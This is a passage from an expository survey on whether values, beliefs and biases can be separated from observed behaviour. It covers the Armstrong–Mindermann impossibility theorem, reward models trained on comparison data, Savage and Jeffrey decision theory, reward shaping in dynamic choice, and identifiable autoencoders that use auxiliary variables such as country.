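The degenerate pairs come close to this minimum. A programmer can get the indifferent pair by taking the program for the policy, setting the reward function to zero and adding an instruction to ignore it. The greedy pair needs a line that gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to anything else, and a line that picks the action with the highest reward. The anti-greedy pair needs the same lines and two minus signs. If converting any compatible pair into a degenerate one adds at most c bits, the degenerate pairs are within c bits of the shortest compatible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language "c-reasonable" when c bits are enough for these conversions and for negating any pair. In such a language, the negated explanation of Alice is within c bits of the intended one.

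Finally, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the intended pair is longer than the degenerate ones because it has to specify every bias and its strength. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Their third reason is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour without finding one.

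### Does the simplicity argument hold?

Which pair is simplest depends on the programming language. A language could use the single character "0" to stand for the intended pair, and then simplicity would favour that pair. Complexities in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but the constant can be arbitrarily large. In most scientific uses of Occam's razor, the choice of language matters less as data accumulate, because wrong theories make wrong predictions. But compatible pairs all make the same predictions, so more data cannot reduce any advantage the language gives to one of them.

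The size of c matters too. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit, so 10 extra bits make it about a thousand times less probable. Two explanations within c bits of each other are therefore about equally probable only if c is tiny. The same NeurIPS reviewer complained that the draft set no upper limit on its constant, and that the number of pairs as simple as the degenerate ones grows exponentially with it. The published theorem sets no limit either, requiring only that c seem intuitively low enough. It shows that the degenerate pairs can't be much longer than the intended one, but not that they are shorter.

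Whether the degenerate pairs are shorter than the intended pair depends on the last step of the argument, which is the weakest. If Alice's brain contains something like a planner and a reward function, describing those two parts could be the shortest way to describe her behaviour. Every degenerate pair would then contain the intended pair, as the shortest way to specify her policy π, and would be slightly longer. The complexity of human biases is not evidence against this, because those biases make the policy complex too. Nor is the long history of failure to find a short description of the intended pair, since nobody has found a short program for human behaviour either.

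Armstrong and Mindermann's better reason is that the intended pair contains information that the policy lacks. It implies how much reward Alice loses by each choice, here 0.5 for going into the doughnut shop, whereas the indifferent and greedy pairs imply that she loses none by any choice. A program for the intended pair must be long enough to produce both the behaviour and these losses. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, express this using entropy, a measure of uncertainty, as H(R, p) > H(π). That inequality holds because many pairs share a policy. But entropy is an average over all the possibilities, and it doesn't determine the length of the shortest program for one particular pair. If the shortest program for the policy already computes it from the intended pair, computing the losses takes only a few more instructions.

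The earlier draft assumed that the costs were complex even for someone who knew the policy. The reviewer first called this a strong, unjustified assumption, but then found the authors' explanation convincing and raised the paper's score. The published paper presents the claim as an informal conjecture, which seems appropriate.

Physicists can find real laws despite a similar ambiguity, because they see the same laws act on many starting conditions. The history of the universe could also be explained by a law that lists everything that happens and uses no initial conditions. But that law would predict the same outcome for every experiment, so two experiments with different outcomes would refute it. Alice, however, has only one reward function, so her entire policy shows only what her planner does with a single input.

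The negated pair is a harder problem, because it doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the intended pair is the shortest, its opposite is nearly as short. A language with a built-in command for maximising and none for minimising would favour one of them by a few bits, but only because of how the language was designed, and engineers routinely use both operations. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a measure of how strongly a policy pursues a given goal, and the measure has the same symmetry. A mouse that reliably avoids the cheese can score as high for pursuing cheese as one that reliably finds it. The paper mentions that one could give the first mouse a negative score instead. For people, that would mean assuming that they tend to get what they want rather than the opposite, which almost everyone would accept but observation can't establish.

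### Other ways to rule out the empty explanations

Program length may be the wrong measure of simplicity, but counting running time as well would not penalise the indifferent pair, which runs the policy only once. The greedy pair looks slower, because its planner computes the reward for every available action and each computation runs the whole policy. With two actions this doubles the work, which adds only one bit under a measure that adds the logarithm of the running time to the program length. A stricter measure adds the running time itself. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid the extra running time with a planner that reads the reward function's program, finds the policy inside and runs it once, though this requires planners that can inspect programs.

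Another proposal requires the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This rules out all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that is indifferent in some states and greedy in the rest.

A more promising criterion comes from the researcher Kosoy. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes it as selecting a simple utility function on which only complex policies score as well as the observed policy. The greedy pair fails because its reward function is about as complex as the policy. The zero reward function fails because every policy scores equally well on it, including very simple ones. The anti-greedy pair fails because Alice's behaviour is the worst possible under its rewards, so simple policies do better.

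This criterion removes all the empty explanations, but it selects the wrong explanation of Alice's behaviour. Under her intended rewards, going into the doughnut shop is the worst outcome, so any policy does at least as well as hers. If a doughnut were worth more to her than the café meal, no other policy would do as well as hers. The criterion therefore favours the explanation that she loves doughnuts over the one in which she gives in to temptation. It treats a systematic mistake as a preference because it assumes that people are good at getting what they want.

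People routinely judge one another's wants and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem also applies to human observers, who must therefore share "normative assumptions" that they didn't learn from behaviour. Gorman and Armstrong give the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this isn't a good thing. They think a complete list of such assumptions would be too long to write by hand. Agreement doesn't show that the assumptions are true, because everyone in a culture could mistake the same habit for a preference.

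### A planner is not another coordinate

The impossibility theorem for unlabelled data also rests on observational equivalence, but in its setting, value and belief are two coordinates that an unknown rule jointly turns into behaviour. The false coordinates, such as the rotated ones, are a one-to-one function of the true ones, so they still contain all the information about what people want. This is why a hundred labelled images helped Träuble and colleagues disentangle their coordinates.

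A planner takes a reward function as input, but its output need not depend on that input. In the indifferent explanation, everyone's reward function is zero, so recombining the reward functions can't reveal what Alice wants. The planner contains whatever distinguishes her from Beth, who took the long route. This problem arises even with a single person, whereas the rotation works by preserving the distribution of factors across a population. Restricting the shape of that distribution, for example by requiring the sharp peaks that identify factors in some newer theorems, therefore doesn't help without also restricting the planner.

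Gorman and Armstrong link the two problems when they write that nobody can learn human values "unsupervised". In their account, normative assumptions serve as the labels, though nobody can check an assumption by looking, as they could check the label on a picture.

### Reward, attention and habit in comparison data

A reader might hope that the trouble comes from allowing such strange planners. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, shows that a much more ordinary kind is enough. The data are choices between pairs of options, such as two answers from a chatbot. Developers use such choices to train reward models, which score a chatbot's answers, and usually assume that the log-odds of choosing one answer over another equal the difference between their rewards. Xing replaces this with

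ℓ = η + βΔ.

Here ℓ is the log-odds of choosing the first answer, and Δ is how much better than the second the person would judge it after full consideration. Attention, β, is zero or positive and can vary between pairs of answers. The default, η, covers influences unrelated to quality, such as a habit of picking whichever answer comes first. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, β and η belong to the planner and Δ comes from the reward function.

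Xing's Proposition 3 is that comparison data can't separate the three. Choose any rewards and any attention levels, and set η = ℓ − βΔ for each pair. The model then reproduces every choice probability exactly. Suppose people choose the first of two answers 73% of the time, which is a log-odds of 1. All of these explanations fit:

| Difference in reward, Δ | Attention, β | Default, η | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
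| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| −2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

In the second row, the first answer is far better, but most people don't notice why. In the third row, the first answer is worse, and people pick it out of habit.

If there are no defaults, a majority for one answer means that it is the better one, because attention can't be negative. Only the size of the difference remains unknown. Ruling out negative attention also excludes the negated explanation, since nobody attends to a comparison in order to choose the worse answer. Even so, a standard reward model can get the order wrong. Xing considers three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards 2, 1 and 0. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C because the flaw in C is obvious next to B. Every majority favours the better answer, but if each pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting scores are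 about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, which puts B first. This happens because the standard model attributes B's large majority over C to a large difference in quality rather than to how easy that comparison was.

Real votes show some of the same inconsistency. Xing analysed 15,001 votes between pairs of language models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbot answers. If each model had a single score, the log-odds around any loop of comparisons would add up to zero, apart from chance. Departures from this rule made up 4.2% of the total variation. Chance alone would produce 2.5% on average, and would produce a share this large less than 1% of the time. Uneven attention could explain the excess, but as Xing points out, so could pooling votes from many people on many questions.

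Response times may help where votes don't. In an experiment that Xing reanalysed, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried almost no information about how much closer one bar was (0.0001 bits), while the time taken carried 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. But response times are behaviour too, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to a record that includes them. Inferring values from them requires assuming that people hesitate longer over close calls. The researchers could check this for the bars because they had set the angles. To check it for two chatbot answers or two dinners, they would first need to know how much more the person wanted one than the other.

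## Can behaviour alone separate values from beliefs?

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem depends on the observer not knowing how well a person chooses. If the observer knows that the person always takes the option they consider best, the observer can rule out planners with unknown biases, but still has to work out how much of the behaviour comes from what the person wants and how much from what they believe.

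### Soup on a rainy day

A person can choose one of two vouchers for a bowl of soup tomorrow, one valid only if it rains and the other only if it stays dry. The expected utility of each voucher is the probability the person assigns to the required weather, multiplied by the value they place on soup in that weather. They may value soup more on a wet day. Economists call utility state-dependent when the value of an outcome varies with the state of the world in which it occurs.

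| The person | Believed chance of rain, dry | Worth of soup in rain, dry | Expected utility of rain voucher, dry voucher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure about the weather, prefers soup in the rain | 0.5, 0.5 | 4, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Expects rain, prefers soup when it is dry | 0.8, 0.2 | 2.5, 5 | 2, 1 |

Both people take the rain voucher. They would also make the same choice between any other options if the values they place on everything else differ in the same proportions. Expected utility is the sum of p(s)u(s, x) over the states s, where x is the outcome in that state, so beliefs and utilities enter only as a product. For any other beliefs q that rule out the same states as p, combining q with the utilities u(s, x)p(s)/q(s) produces the same choices. Behaviour therefore shows which states a person considers impossible, but nothing else about their beliefs.

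The two people would choose differently if both came to believe that the chance of rain was 50%. The first already believes this and would still choose the rain voucher. The second would switch to the dry voucher, which would now be worth 2.5 to them, compared with 1.25 for the rain voucher. But an observer can use this test only if they know the new belief. Suppose instead that both people see dark clouds, which are three times as common before rain as before dry weather, and update by Bayes' rule. The ratio of the rain voucher's expected value to the dry voucher's rises from 2:1 to 6:1 for both people, so they still make the same choice.

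### Savage's assumption

In 1954, Leonard Savage proposed the best-known way to remove this freedom. In his theory, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, an act assigns an outcome to every possible state. If a person's preferences among all such acts satisfy Savage's six axioms, they fit exactly one probability function and a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. Utility depends only on the outcome, so soup has the same utility in any weather.

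Under this assumption, anyone who prefers the rain voucher must think rain more likely than not. The observer can measure how likely they think it is by comparing the voucher with a guaranteed cup of coffee. Suppose the person is indifferent between the coffee and a raffle ticket with a 2/3 chance of winning soup. If getting nothing has a utility of 0 and soup has a utility of 1, the coffee has a utility of 2/3. If the person is also indifferent between the coffee and the rain voucher, they must think rain has a probability of 2/3.

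Yet both people in the table could make these choices. Suppose coffee is worth two-thirds as much as soup to each of them, whatever the weather. For the first person, a sure coffee has an expected utility of 0.5 × 8/3 + 0.5 × 4/3 = 2, the same as the rain voucher. Both options also have an expected utility of 2 for the second person. Savage's method would therefore assign both people a 2/3 probability of rain, although one believes it is 0.5 and the other 0.8. The choices determine a unique probability only if we assume that soup is worth the same in both kinds of weather.

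Both of these people satisfy State Neutrality, one of Savage's axioms, which requires that learning the state should not change which of two outcomes a person prefers. They both prefer soup to coffee, and coffee to nothing, in any weather. The axiom constrains only that order, which an observer can check against behaviour. The observer still has to assume how much more soup is worth in the rain.

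If outcomes are described more finely, "soup on a rainy day" and "soup on a dry day" could have different utilities. But Savage's theorem needs preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, including an impossible act that delivers soup on a rainy day if the day is dry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* mention a 2018 result by Gaifman and Liu that greatly reduces this demand. Gaifman and Liu need only two outcomes that a person could have in every state, but they still assume that each is worth the same in every state.

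### What remains in Jeffrey's theory

Richard Jeffrey avoided impossible acts by treating acts, states and outcomes alike as propositions, such as "the restaurant has the dish" or "I cross town". The desirability of a proposition A is an average over the different ways Aᵢ in which it could be true:

Des(A) = Σ Des(Aᵢ) P(Aᵢ | A).

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that preferences satisfying Jeffrey's conditions fit some pair of probability and desirability functions, but usually they fit many. Set the zero of desirability so that a proposition true in every case has Des = 0. Then take any number c for which 1 + c·Des(A) is always positive, and define

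P′(A) = P(A)(1 + c·Des(A)),  Des′(A) = Des(A)/(1 + c·Des(A)).

The product of probability and desirability stays the same, and Des′ rises whenever Des does, so the order of preference doesn't change. Suppose a person gives the dish a 0.4 chance of being in stock, with desirability 1.5, and a 0.6 chance of being sold out, with desirability −1. With c = 0.5, the probabilities become 0.7 and 0.3, and the desirabilities become about 0.86 and −2. The same preferences fit both someone who expects to miss the dish and someone who expects to find it but would be more upset to miss it.

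This freedom is much narrower than in the soup example, because a single number c controls it. It disappears if desirability has no upper or lower limit, since 1 + c·Des would then be negative for some propositions unless c were zero. But Jeffrey's theory starts from preferences between all propositions, including "it rains" and "it stays dry", which nobody gets to choose between, so someone who only watches behaviour has less information than Bolker's theorem assumes.

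According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this lack of uniqueness may be one of the main reasons economists have largely ignored the theory. The philosopher James Joyce thinks this lack of uniqueness is right, because reasonable conditions on preferences shouldn't be enough to determine a person's beliefs. He would add separate conditions on the person's judgements about which propositions are more likely. An observer would then have to learn those judgements from something other than preferences.

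A second kind of choice can sometimes supply the missing information. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Scrutiny and Conservatism*, consider a doctor who first decides which treatments to make available, then sees a diagnostic report and picks one. She knows that people may later compare her choice with the treatment that would have turned out best. In their example, adding an experimental treatment raises the patient's expected benefit from 6 to 6.5, but raises the benefit achievable with perfect hindsight from 8 to 10. The doctor leaves the experimental treatment out if the weight she puts on falling short of hindsight exceeds 1/3.

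Her decisions about what to make available aren't enough to separate the weight she puts on criticism from the quality of her private information, because better information combined with a greater dread of criticism can produce the same decisions. The treatments she later picks do reveal her information, since dread doesn't affect that choice in the model. Together, the two kinds of choice determine the weight, but only because the model specifies in advance which decision the dread affects.

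### Two hundred unknowns and ten observations

Many choices also affect what a person can do later. Economists model such behaviour with dynamic discrete choice, which uses states s, actions a and rewards r(s, a), as Armstrong and Mindermann do. But here p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the person believes they have of moving to state s′, and the person multiplies rewards by a discount factor γ for each period of delay.

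The choices still look random to an observer. Economists usually attribute this to temporary influences on reward that the person can see but the observer can't, while machine-learning researchers often assume that the person gains something from varying their actions. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that both accounts lead to the same softmax rule and so to the same data.

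In a model with 10 states and 2 actions, an observer can learn 10 numbers from behaviour, the probability of taking the first action in each state. There are 201 unknowns: 20 rewards, one discount factor and 180 numbers describing the person's beliefs. The beliefs give 180 because each of the 20 combinations of state and action has 10 believed probabilities, one for each possible next state, and any 9 of them determine the tenth. (A formula in Rawat and Rust gives 211 because it is based on a slightly different count.) Even an observer who knew all the beliefs and the discount factor would have to infer 20 rewards from 10 probabilities.

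The ten missing numbers correspond to reward shaping, the adjustment by a potential that the softmax rule can't detect. To see why, let Q(s, a) be the total value of taking action a in state s, and let V(s) be the value of being in s before choosing. With the noise scale set to 1,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)],  V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a),

and the probability of the action is exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). E is the average over the next states the person expects. Now choose any number h(s) for each state and change the reward to

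r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s).

If Q and V both fall by h(s), the first equation still holds because the extra γE[h(s′)] in the reward cancels the fall in the next state's value. The second equation also holds because every Q in a state falls by the same amount. Q − V therefore stays the same, and so does every choice probability. The value of h can be chosen freely for each of the ten states.

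### When the tram changes its route

Suppose that every evening a person takes either a tram to a restaurant or a bus to a park, and then goes home. With γ = 0.9 and no reward for the bus ride itself, the three explanations in the table fit the person's choices equally well.

| Explanation | Reward for tram ride | Reward at restaurant, park | Where the person thinks the tram goes | Takes the tram now | Takes it after the routes swap |
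|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the meal | 0 | 2, 1 | Restaurant | 71% | 29% |
| Enjoys the tram | 1.8 | 0, 1 | Restaurant | 71% | 94% |
| Wants the park, confuses the routes | 0 | 1, 2 | Park | 71% | 71% |

The second row is a shaped version of the first, with h = 2 at the restaurant and zero elsewhere. The reward for being at the restaurant falls by 2, and the reward for the ride there rises by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. As long as the tram goes to the restaurant, nobody can separate the pleasure of the ride from the pleasure of arriving from behaviour alone.

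In the last column, the tram and the bus exchange destinations and the person knows it. After the swap, someone who wants the meal usually takes the bus, but someone who enjoys the tram has even more reason to take it, because it now leads to the park. Rawat and Rust state more generally that equivalent rewards can predict different behaviour as soon as the transition probabilities change. The third explanation combines different values with a false belief that hides the difference, and it involves no shaping.

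### What economists assume instead

Rational expectations is the assumption that people's beliefs match the true frequencies. An analyst who makes it can estimate the transition probabilities from the data, which removes all 180 unknown beliefs. The assumption is most plausible for things people do often and see the results of. For example, a person who confused the tram with the bus would discover the mistake on the first evening. The assumption is much less plausible for choosing a pension or agreeing to an operation. Analysts commonly assume a value for the discount factor as well.

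To remove the remaining ten unknowns, they may assume that they know the reward of one action in each state, the anchor action. Kang proves that this is enough. Suppose the anchor's reward is zero. Its Q is then γE[V(s′)], and the softmax rule makes Q equal to V(s) plus the logarithm of the probability π of choosing the anchor. Combining the two gives

V(s) = γE[V(s′)] − log π(anchor | s).

With ten states, these are ten linear equations in the ten unknown values of V, with exactly one solution. The observed probabilities then give Q for every other action, and subtracting γE[V(s′)] from Q gives that action's reward. In John Rust's study of bus engines, the anchor action is engine replacement, which has a known cost.

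Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent, whereas Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous". The choice of anchor is harmless for describing present behaviour, since some shaped reward always satisfies it. But once the environment changes, the model's predictions depend on whether the anchor is true. Suppose an analyst assumed that the bus ride, the restaurant and the park were all worth nothing. The estimated value of the tram ride would be 0.9, and the model would fit the 71% perfectly. It would also predict 71% after the routes swapped, when the correct figure for someone who wanted the meal was 29%.

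### Beliefs behind a tennis serve

Analysts can also start from known rewards and infer the beliefs. In a game, the rules give a natural reward. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, studied how top professionals choose between serving to the receiver's left, right or body. They assumed that winning the service game is worth 1 to the server and losing it 0. The beliefs to infer are the server's estimates of the chances that a serve in each direction will land in, and that the server will then win the point. Volunteers had recorded the direction and result of each serve, so the researchers could estimate the true chances and compare them with the beliefs that would best explain the players' choices.

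Even with the reward known, the researchers had to simplify the model. It has 324 combinations of score and recent serve directions, and without restrictions it would need 4,536 parameters for each pair of players. The researchers reduced these to 44 by assuming a simpler form for how the probabilities depend on the score and earlier serves.

They then compared three planning depths, in which a server tries to win the whole game, the current point or only the current serve. Planning for the current point usually fitted best. Given the beliefs inferred under that model, planning further ahead would have gained the servers almost nothing, so Anderson and colleagues attribute most of the poor choices to false beliefs. They calculate that with the best serves, Rafael Nadal would have won 91.5% of his service games against Novak Djokovic instead of 71%, if Djokovic had not adapted. Small mistakes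 matter because a game has several points, so raising the chance of winning each point from 50% to 55% raises the chance of winning the game from 50% to 62.3%.

This study comes closer than the others here to separating belief from capability in real behaviour, but the inferred beliefs depend on the assumed planning depth. If the servers were planning for the whole game, their beliefs would have to be more pessimistic to explain their choices. The researchers nearly always rejected that explanation because such beliefs were too far from the serves' actual results. They could do this only because they had data on those results as well as on the choices.

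The evidence that the players made mistakes at all also depends on the model. Several earlier studies had found that serves to the left and right won equally often. Anderson and colleagues tested whether serves in the two directions were equally likely to win the point. They rejected this for nine of ten server–receiver pairs when their model included "muscle memory", the effect of recent serves on the next one, and for only two pairs when it did not.

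Asking the players might not have given a better answer. In *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (2026), college players served at targets they had named, and the researchers calculated each player's best target from that player's errors. The named targets were riskier than the best targets, but the serves centred much closer to the best targets. An analyst who relied on the named targets would have judged the players' decisions to be worse than they were.

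### Predictions that survive the ambiguity

An observer can make some predictions without knowing which explanation is right. Suppose the tram and the bus keep their routes, but the tram fare rises by an amount worth 0.5 on the reward scale. The log-odds of taking the tram fall from 0.9 to 0.4 whether the person wants the meal, the ride or the park, so under all three explanations in the tram table, the person is predicted to take the tram 60% of the time. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that important classes of predictions have this property, although others, including some about welfare, depend on the assumptions used to choose one reward.

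Where the explanations differ, an observer may still be able to limit the possibilities. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive limits on which actions an AI agent might take in a new environment. They make the generous assumptions that the agent maximises expected utility, that the observer can see that utility in the data, and that the agent's beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the environment where it trained.

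Their main example is an AI agent that chooses between two treatments to maximise the share of patients who end up healthy. In the training data, 40% of patients have a blood pressure reading of 1 and the rest have 0. The new patients all take a second drug that sets the reading to 1. For the 40% who would have had that reading anyway, the data show that all recover with treatment 1 and half with treatment 0, which gives treatment 1 a lead of 0.2 across the whole population. For the other 60%, nobody has seen what either treatment does once the drug changes their reading, so the agent might believe anything from a further population-wide lead of 0.6 for treatment 1 to a lead of 0.6 for treatment 0. The agent's estimate of treatment 1's overall lead could therefore be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, so the observer can't rule out the agent choosing either treatment.

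These bounds are tight, meaning that some set of beliefs consistent with the data reaches each end. An observer could rule out treatment 0 only if the known lead of treatment 1 exceeded the share of patients with unknown outcomes. So even if an agent's values are known and its beliefs about everything it has tried are correct, its behaviour may not reveal what it believes about situations it has never faced.

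The limits widen as the assumptions weaken. If the agent's beliefs about the training environment may be slightly wrong, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between distributions, the range grows to between −0.55 and 0.88. If the observer knows only that the environment will change in some way, Bellot and colleagues prove that past behaviour cannot rule out any action.

The paper also covers the case where the agent pursues its own idea of health instead of the recorded one. If the agent agrees that at least 90% of the patients recorded as healthy are healthy, the advantage of treatment 1 lies between −0.64 and 0.82. With no assumption connecting the agent's utility to the recorded one, the range is −1 to 1, which covers every possible value.

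## What do auxiliary variables make identifiable?

Records of behaviour usually come with other information, such as the date, the person's country or an answer to a survey question. Any of these can serve as an auxiliary variable if it shifts the distribution of people's values, beliefs or capabilities. The impossibility theorem for unlabelled data relies on false factors that have the same distribution as the true ones in a single population. With an auxiliary variable, false factors must fit many populations at once, using the same rule for turning factors into behaviour in each.

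### The identifiable autoencoder

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, proved the central result. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, extended it to noisy records and built it into a variational autoencoder, which they call the identifiable VAE. Their model for a record x, factors z₁, …, zₙ and an auxiliary variable u is

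x = f(z) + ε,  p(z | u) = p₁(z₁ | u) × … × pₙ(zₙ | u).

Here f is an unknown one-to-one rule and ε is noise unrelated to the factors. Changing the setting u alters the distributions of the factors but not f. The factors must be independent within each setting.

The distribution of each factor has k adjustable parameters and belongs to what statisticians call an exponential family. For a Gaussian factor with mean μ and variance σ², k is 2 and the log-density is

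λ₁z + λ₂z² + a term that doesn't depend on z, with λ₁ = μ/σ² and λ₂ = −1/(2σ²).

Each of the n factors has k parameters, so each setting has nk parameters. The theorem requires nk + 1 settings that differ enough. Subtracting one setting's parameters from those of each other setting gives nk lists of differences, and no list may be a weighted sum of the others.

The proof starts with two models that both fit the records in every setting. In each model, the unknown rule contributes a term to the log-probability of a record. This term is the same in all settings, so subtracting the log-probability in the reference setting removes it. This leaves nk linear equations relating the true factors to the other model's factors, and the condition on the settings guarantees that they have a solution. If k is at least 2 and the rule is smooth, a further step shows that each factor in one model corresponds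 to exactly one factor in the other. The learner therefore recovers every factor, up to their order and a separate change of scale in each.

In simulations with five factors and 40 settings of 1,000 observations each, the recovered factors had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones. Three autoencoders that did not use the setting failed to recover the true factors.

Hyvärinen and colleagues instead train a classifier to distinguish real pairs of record and setting from pairs in which the settings have been shuffled. With unlimited data and a one-to-one network, the classifier can do this perfectly only by computing the true factors. With finite data, it may use shortcuts. Khemakhem and colleagues tested a closely related method on records in which one observed variable was enough to reveal the setting. The classifier was accurate but failed to recover the factors. Similarly,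 a classifier trained to distinguish countries could succeed by using the currency in which people paid.

### Seven settings for three factors

Suppose that value, belief and capability are one number each, and that each is Gaussian with a mean and a variance that can change. Then n = 3 and k = 2, so the learner needs seven settings. (The more general theorem of Hyvärinen and colleagues requires 2n + 1 settings, which is also seven here.)

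The simplest set of seven settings would be a reference setting, three settings that each raise the mean of one factor, and three that each increase the variance of one factor. If value has mean 0 and variance 1 in the reference setting, its parameters are (0, −0.5). Raising the mean to 1 changes them to (1, −0.5), and doubling the variance changes them to (0, −0.25). Each of the other six settings therefore changes a different one of the six parameters. Seven countries that differ in every respect would almost certainly meet the condition too.

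For Gaussian factors, the variances have to differ between countries, because different averages are not enough to identify the factors. The rotated factors s and t from the proof of the impossibility theorem, which mix value and belief, remain independent in a country where the averages differ but both variances are still 1, so they fit any number of such countries. But in a country where value has variance 4 and belief has variance 1, s and t have a correlation of 0.6, which rules them out as independent factors.

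Hunger, length of residence and time of day could supply seven settings for the dish that may be sold out. Hunger changes how much people want the dish. Beliefs about when the restaurant has it probably vary more among newcomers to a town than among long-time residents. People are probably less reliable late at night. None of these variables has to affect only one factor.

Even when there are enough settings, they may not differ in enough independent ways. Suppose an analyst records whether each person is hungry, whether they are new in town and whether it is late. This gives eight combinations, one more than necessary. But if each condition adds fixed amounts to the six parameters, regardless of the other two conditions, the eight settings contain only three independent differences. The analyst would need six such conditions, or conditions that change one another's effects. The number of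 settings needed also grows with the number of factors, so a model with a total of fifty values, beliefs and habits, each with two parameters, would need 101 settings.

An auxiliary variable also has to add information that the record doesn't contain. Sorting people by how often they visit the restaurant adds none, and it makes value and belief dependent even if they were independent before. Among equally reliable people who go equally often, those who like the dish less must be more confident of finding it. Hyvärinen and colleagues give the same argument for a sum of two factors. Categories such as "frequent buyer", which companies commonly use to group their customers, are therefore unsuitable as auxiliary variables.

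The theorem also requires that factors map one-to-one onto observations, which limits what it can do for values. The published paper on the identifiable VAE claimed that the result also held for discrete observations, such as whether a person went out or stayed at home. Khemakhem and colleagues later found an error in the proof and withdrew the claim, because a continuous range of factors cannot map one-to-one onto a finite list of outcomes. They report experiments that strongly suggest the factors can still be recovered from discrete observations.

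The other difficulty is that a one-to-one rule gives different records to people with different values. Assuming such a rule excludes the explanation that Alice, who walked into the doughnut shop, would do the same whatever she wanted. That assumption may be reasonable, but the settings don't test it. The theorem also doesn't identify which recovered factor is the value or which end of its scale means wanting something more, so it doesn't exclude the negated explanation, in which Alice's preferences are reversed.

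### Does culture make values and beliefs independent?

Culture looks like a good auxiliary variable because it affects so much of what people want and believe. It shifts values and beliefs together, but that isn't a problem in itself, because the theorem requires them to be independent only among people from the same country. Suppose value and belief both average 1 in a coastal country and −1 in an inland one, with variance 1 and no correlation within either country. If the two populations are the same size, the correlation across both together is 0.5.

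That requirement is still hard to meet, because countries contain regions, religions and social classes that also shift values and beliefs together. An analyst could use finer groups, but no grouping removes the dependence that comes from individuals, since people who want an outcome tend to think it likely in any group.

The consequences depend on whether values influence beliefs or beliefs influence values. Suppose wishful thinking gives everyone a belief b = 0.5v + e, where e is independent of the value v in every country. If v and e both vary enough between countries, the learner recovers the value correctly, but instead of the belief it recovers e, the part of the belief that the value doesn't explain. If instead people come to like what they can easily get, so that v = 0.5b + e with e independent of b, the learner recovers the belief, but its other factor is only the part of the value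 that availability doesn't explain. An assistant that took this factor for the value would underestimate how much people like things they can easily get. Since the rule is unknown, the analyst can't tell from a good fit which case applies.

### A survey of 85,851 people

A model can instead allow the factors to influence one another. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (Garg, Stettler and colleagues, 2026) applies such a model to the World Values Survey, which covers people's values, beliefs and norms in nearly 100 countries. It uses 85,851 responses from 2017 to 2022 and 37 questions that almost everyone answered. It treats each country as a separate setting, with between 382 and 4,018 responses.

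The model has three factors with three levels each. Earlier factors can influence later ones, and each country may change how any factor arises. The model favours explanations in which a country changes few of these mechanisms. It also assumes that the link from factors to answers is the same everywhere, so a Peruvian and a Korean at the same levels of all three factors would give the same answers on average.

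The researchers named the three factors after seeing which survey questions each one affected. Economic hardship affected questions about hardship, demographics affected questions about age and marital status, and cultural conservatism affected questions about work ethic, men's role at work and religion. Hardship and conservatism resemble the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map, which political scientists have long used to compare cultures. In the fitted model, hardship and demographics both influence conservatism, while hardship has almost no influence on demographics. When the model had only two factors, it merged demographics with conservatism.

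These results show that differences between countries can help organise survey answers into interpretable factors, but not that they can separate values from beliefs. Hardship is a circumstance, and age is neither a value nor a belief. Conservatism could easily contain both values and beliefs, since people may care about religion because they believe what it teaches. The assumption about answers is also doubtful across languages and cultures. If people in one country are more reluctant to give extreme answers, their reluctance will show up in the model as a difference in the factors.

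Nobody knows the true factors behind the survey, so Garg and colleagues also tested the method on simulated data. It was wrong 26% of the time about whether a factor had shifted in a given setting. Only nine of the 36 possible shifts were real, so answering "no shift" every time would have been wrong 25% of the time, though it would have found none of the real shifts. When the researchers dropped the requirement that shifts be large enough to detect, the model predicted the data better, but its error rate in identifying shifts rose to 55%. An analyst choosing between the two versions by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the one that was worse at finding the shifts.

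The researchers also analysed political opinions in the United States, using 12 combinations of region and area type (urban, suburban or rural) as settings. They found little more than a single left–right dimension. If opinions on different subjects nearly always shift together between settings, adding similar settings won't separate them.

### One person in many situations

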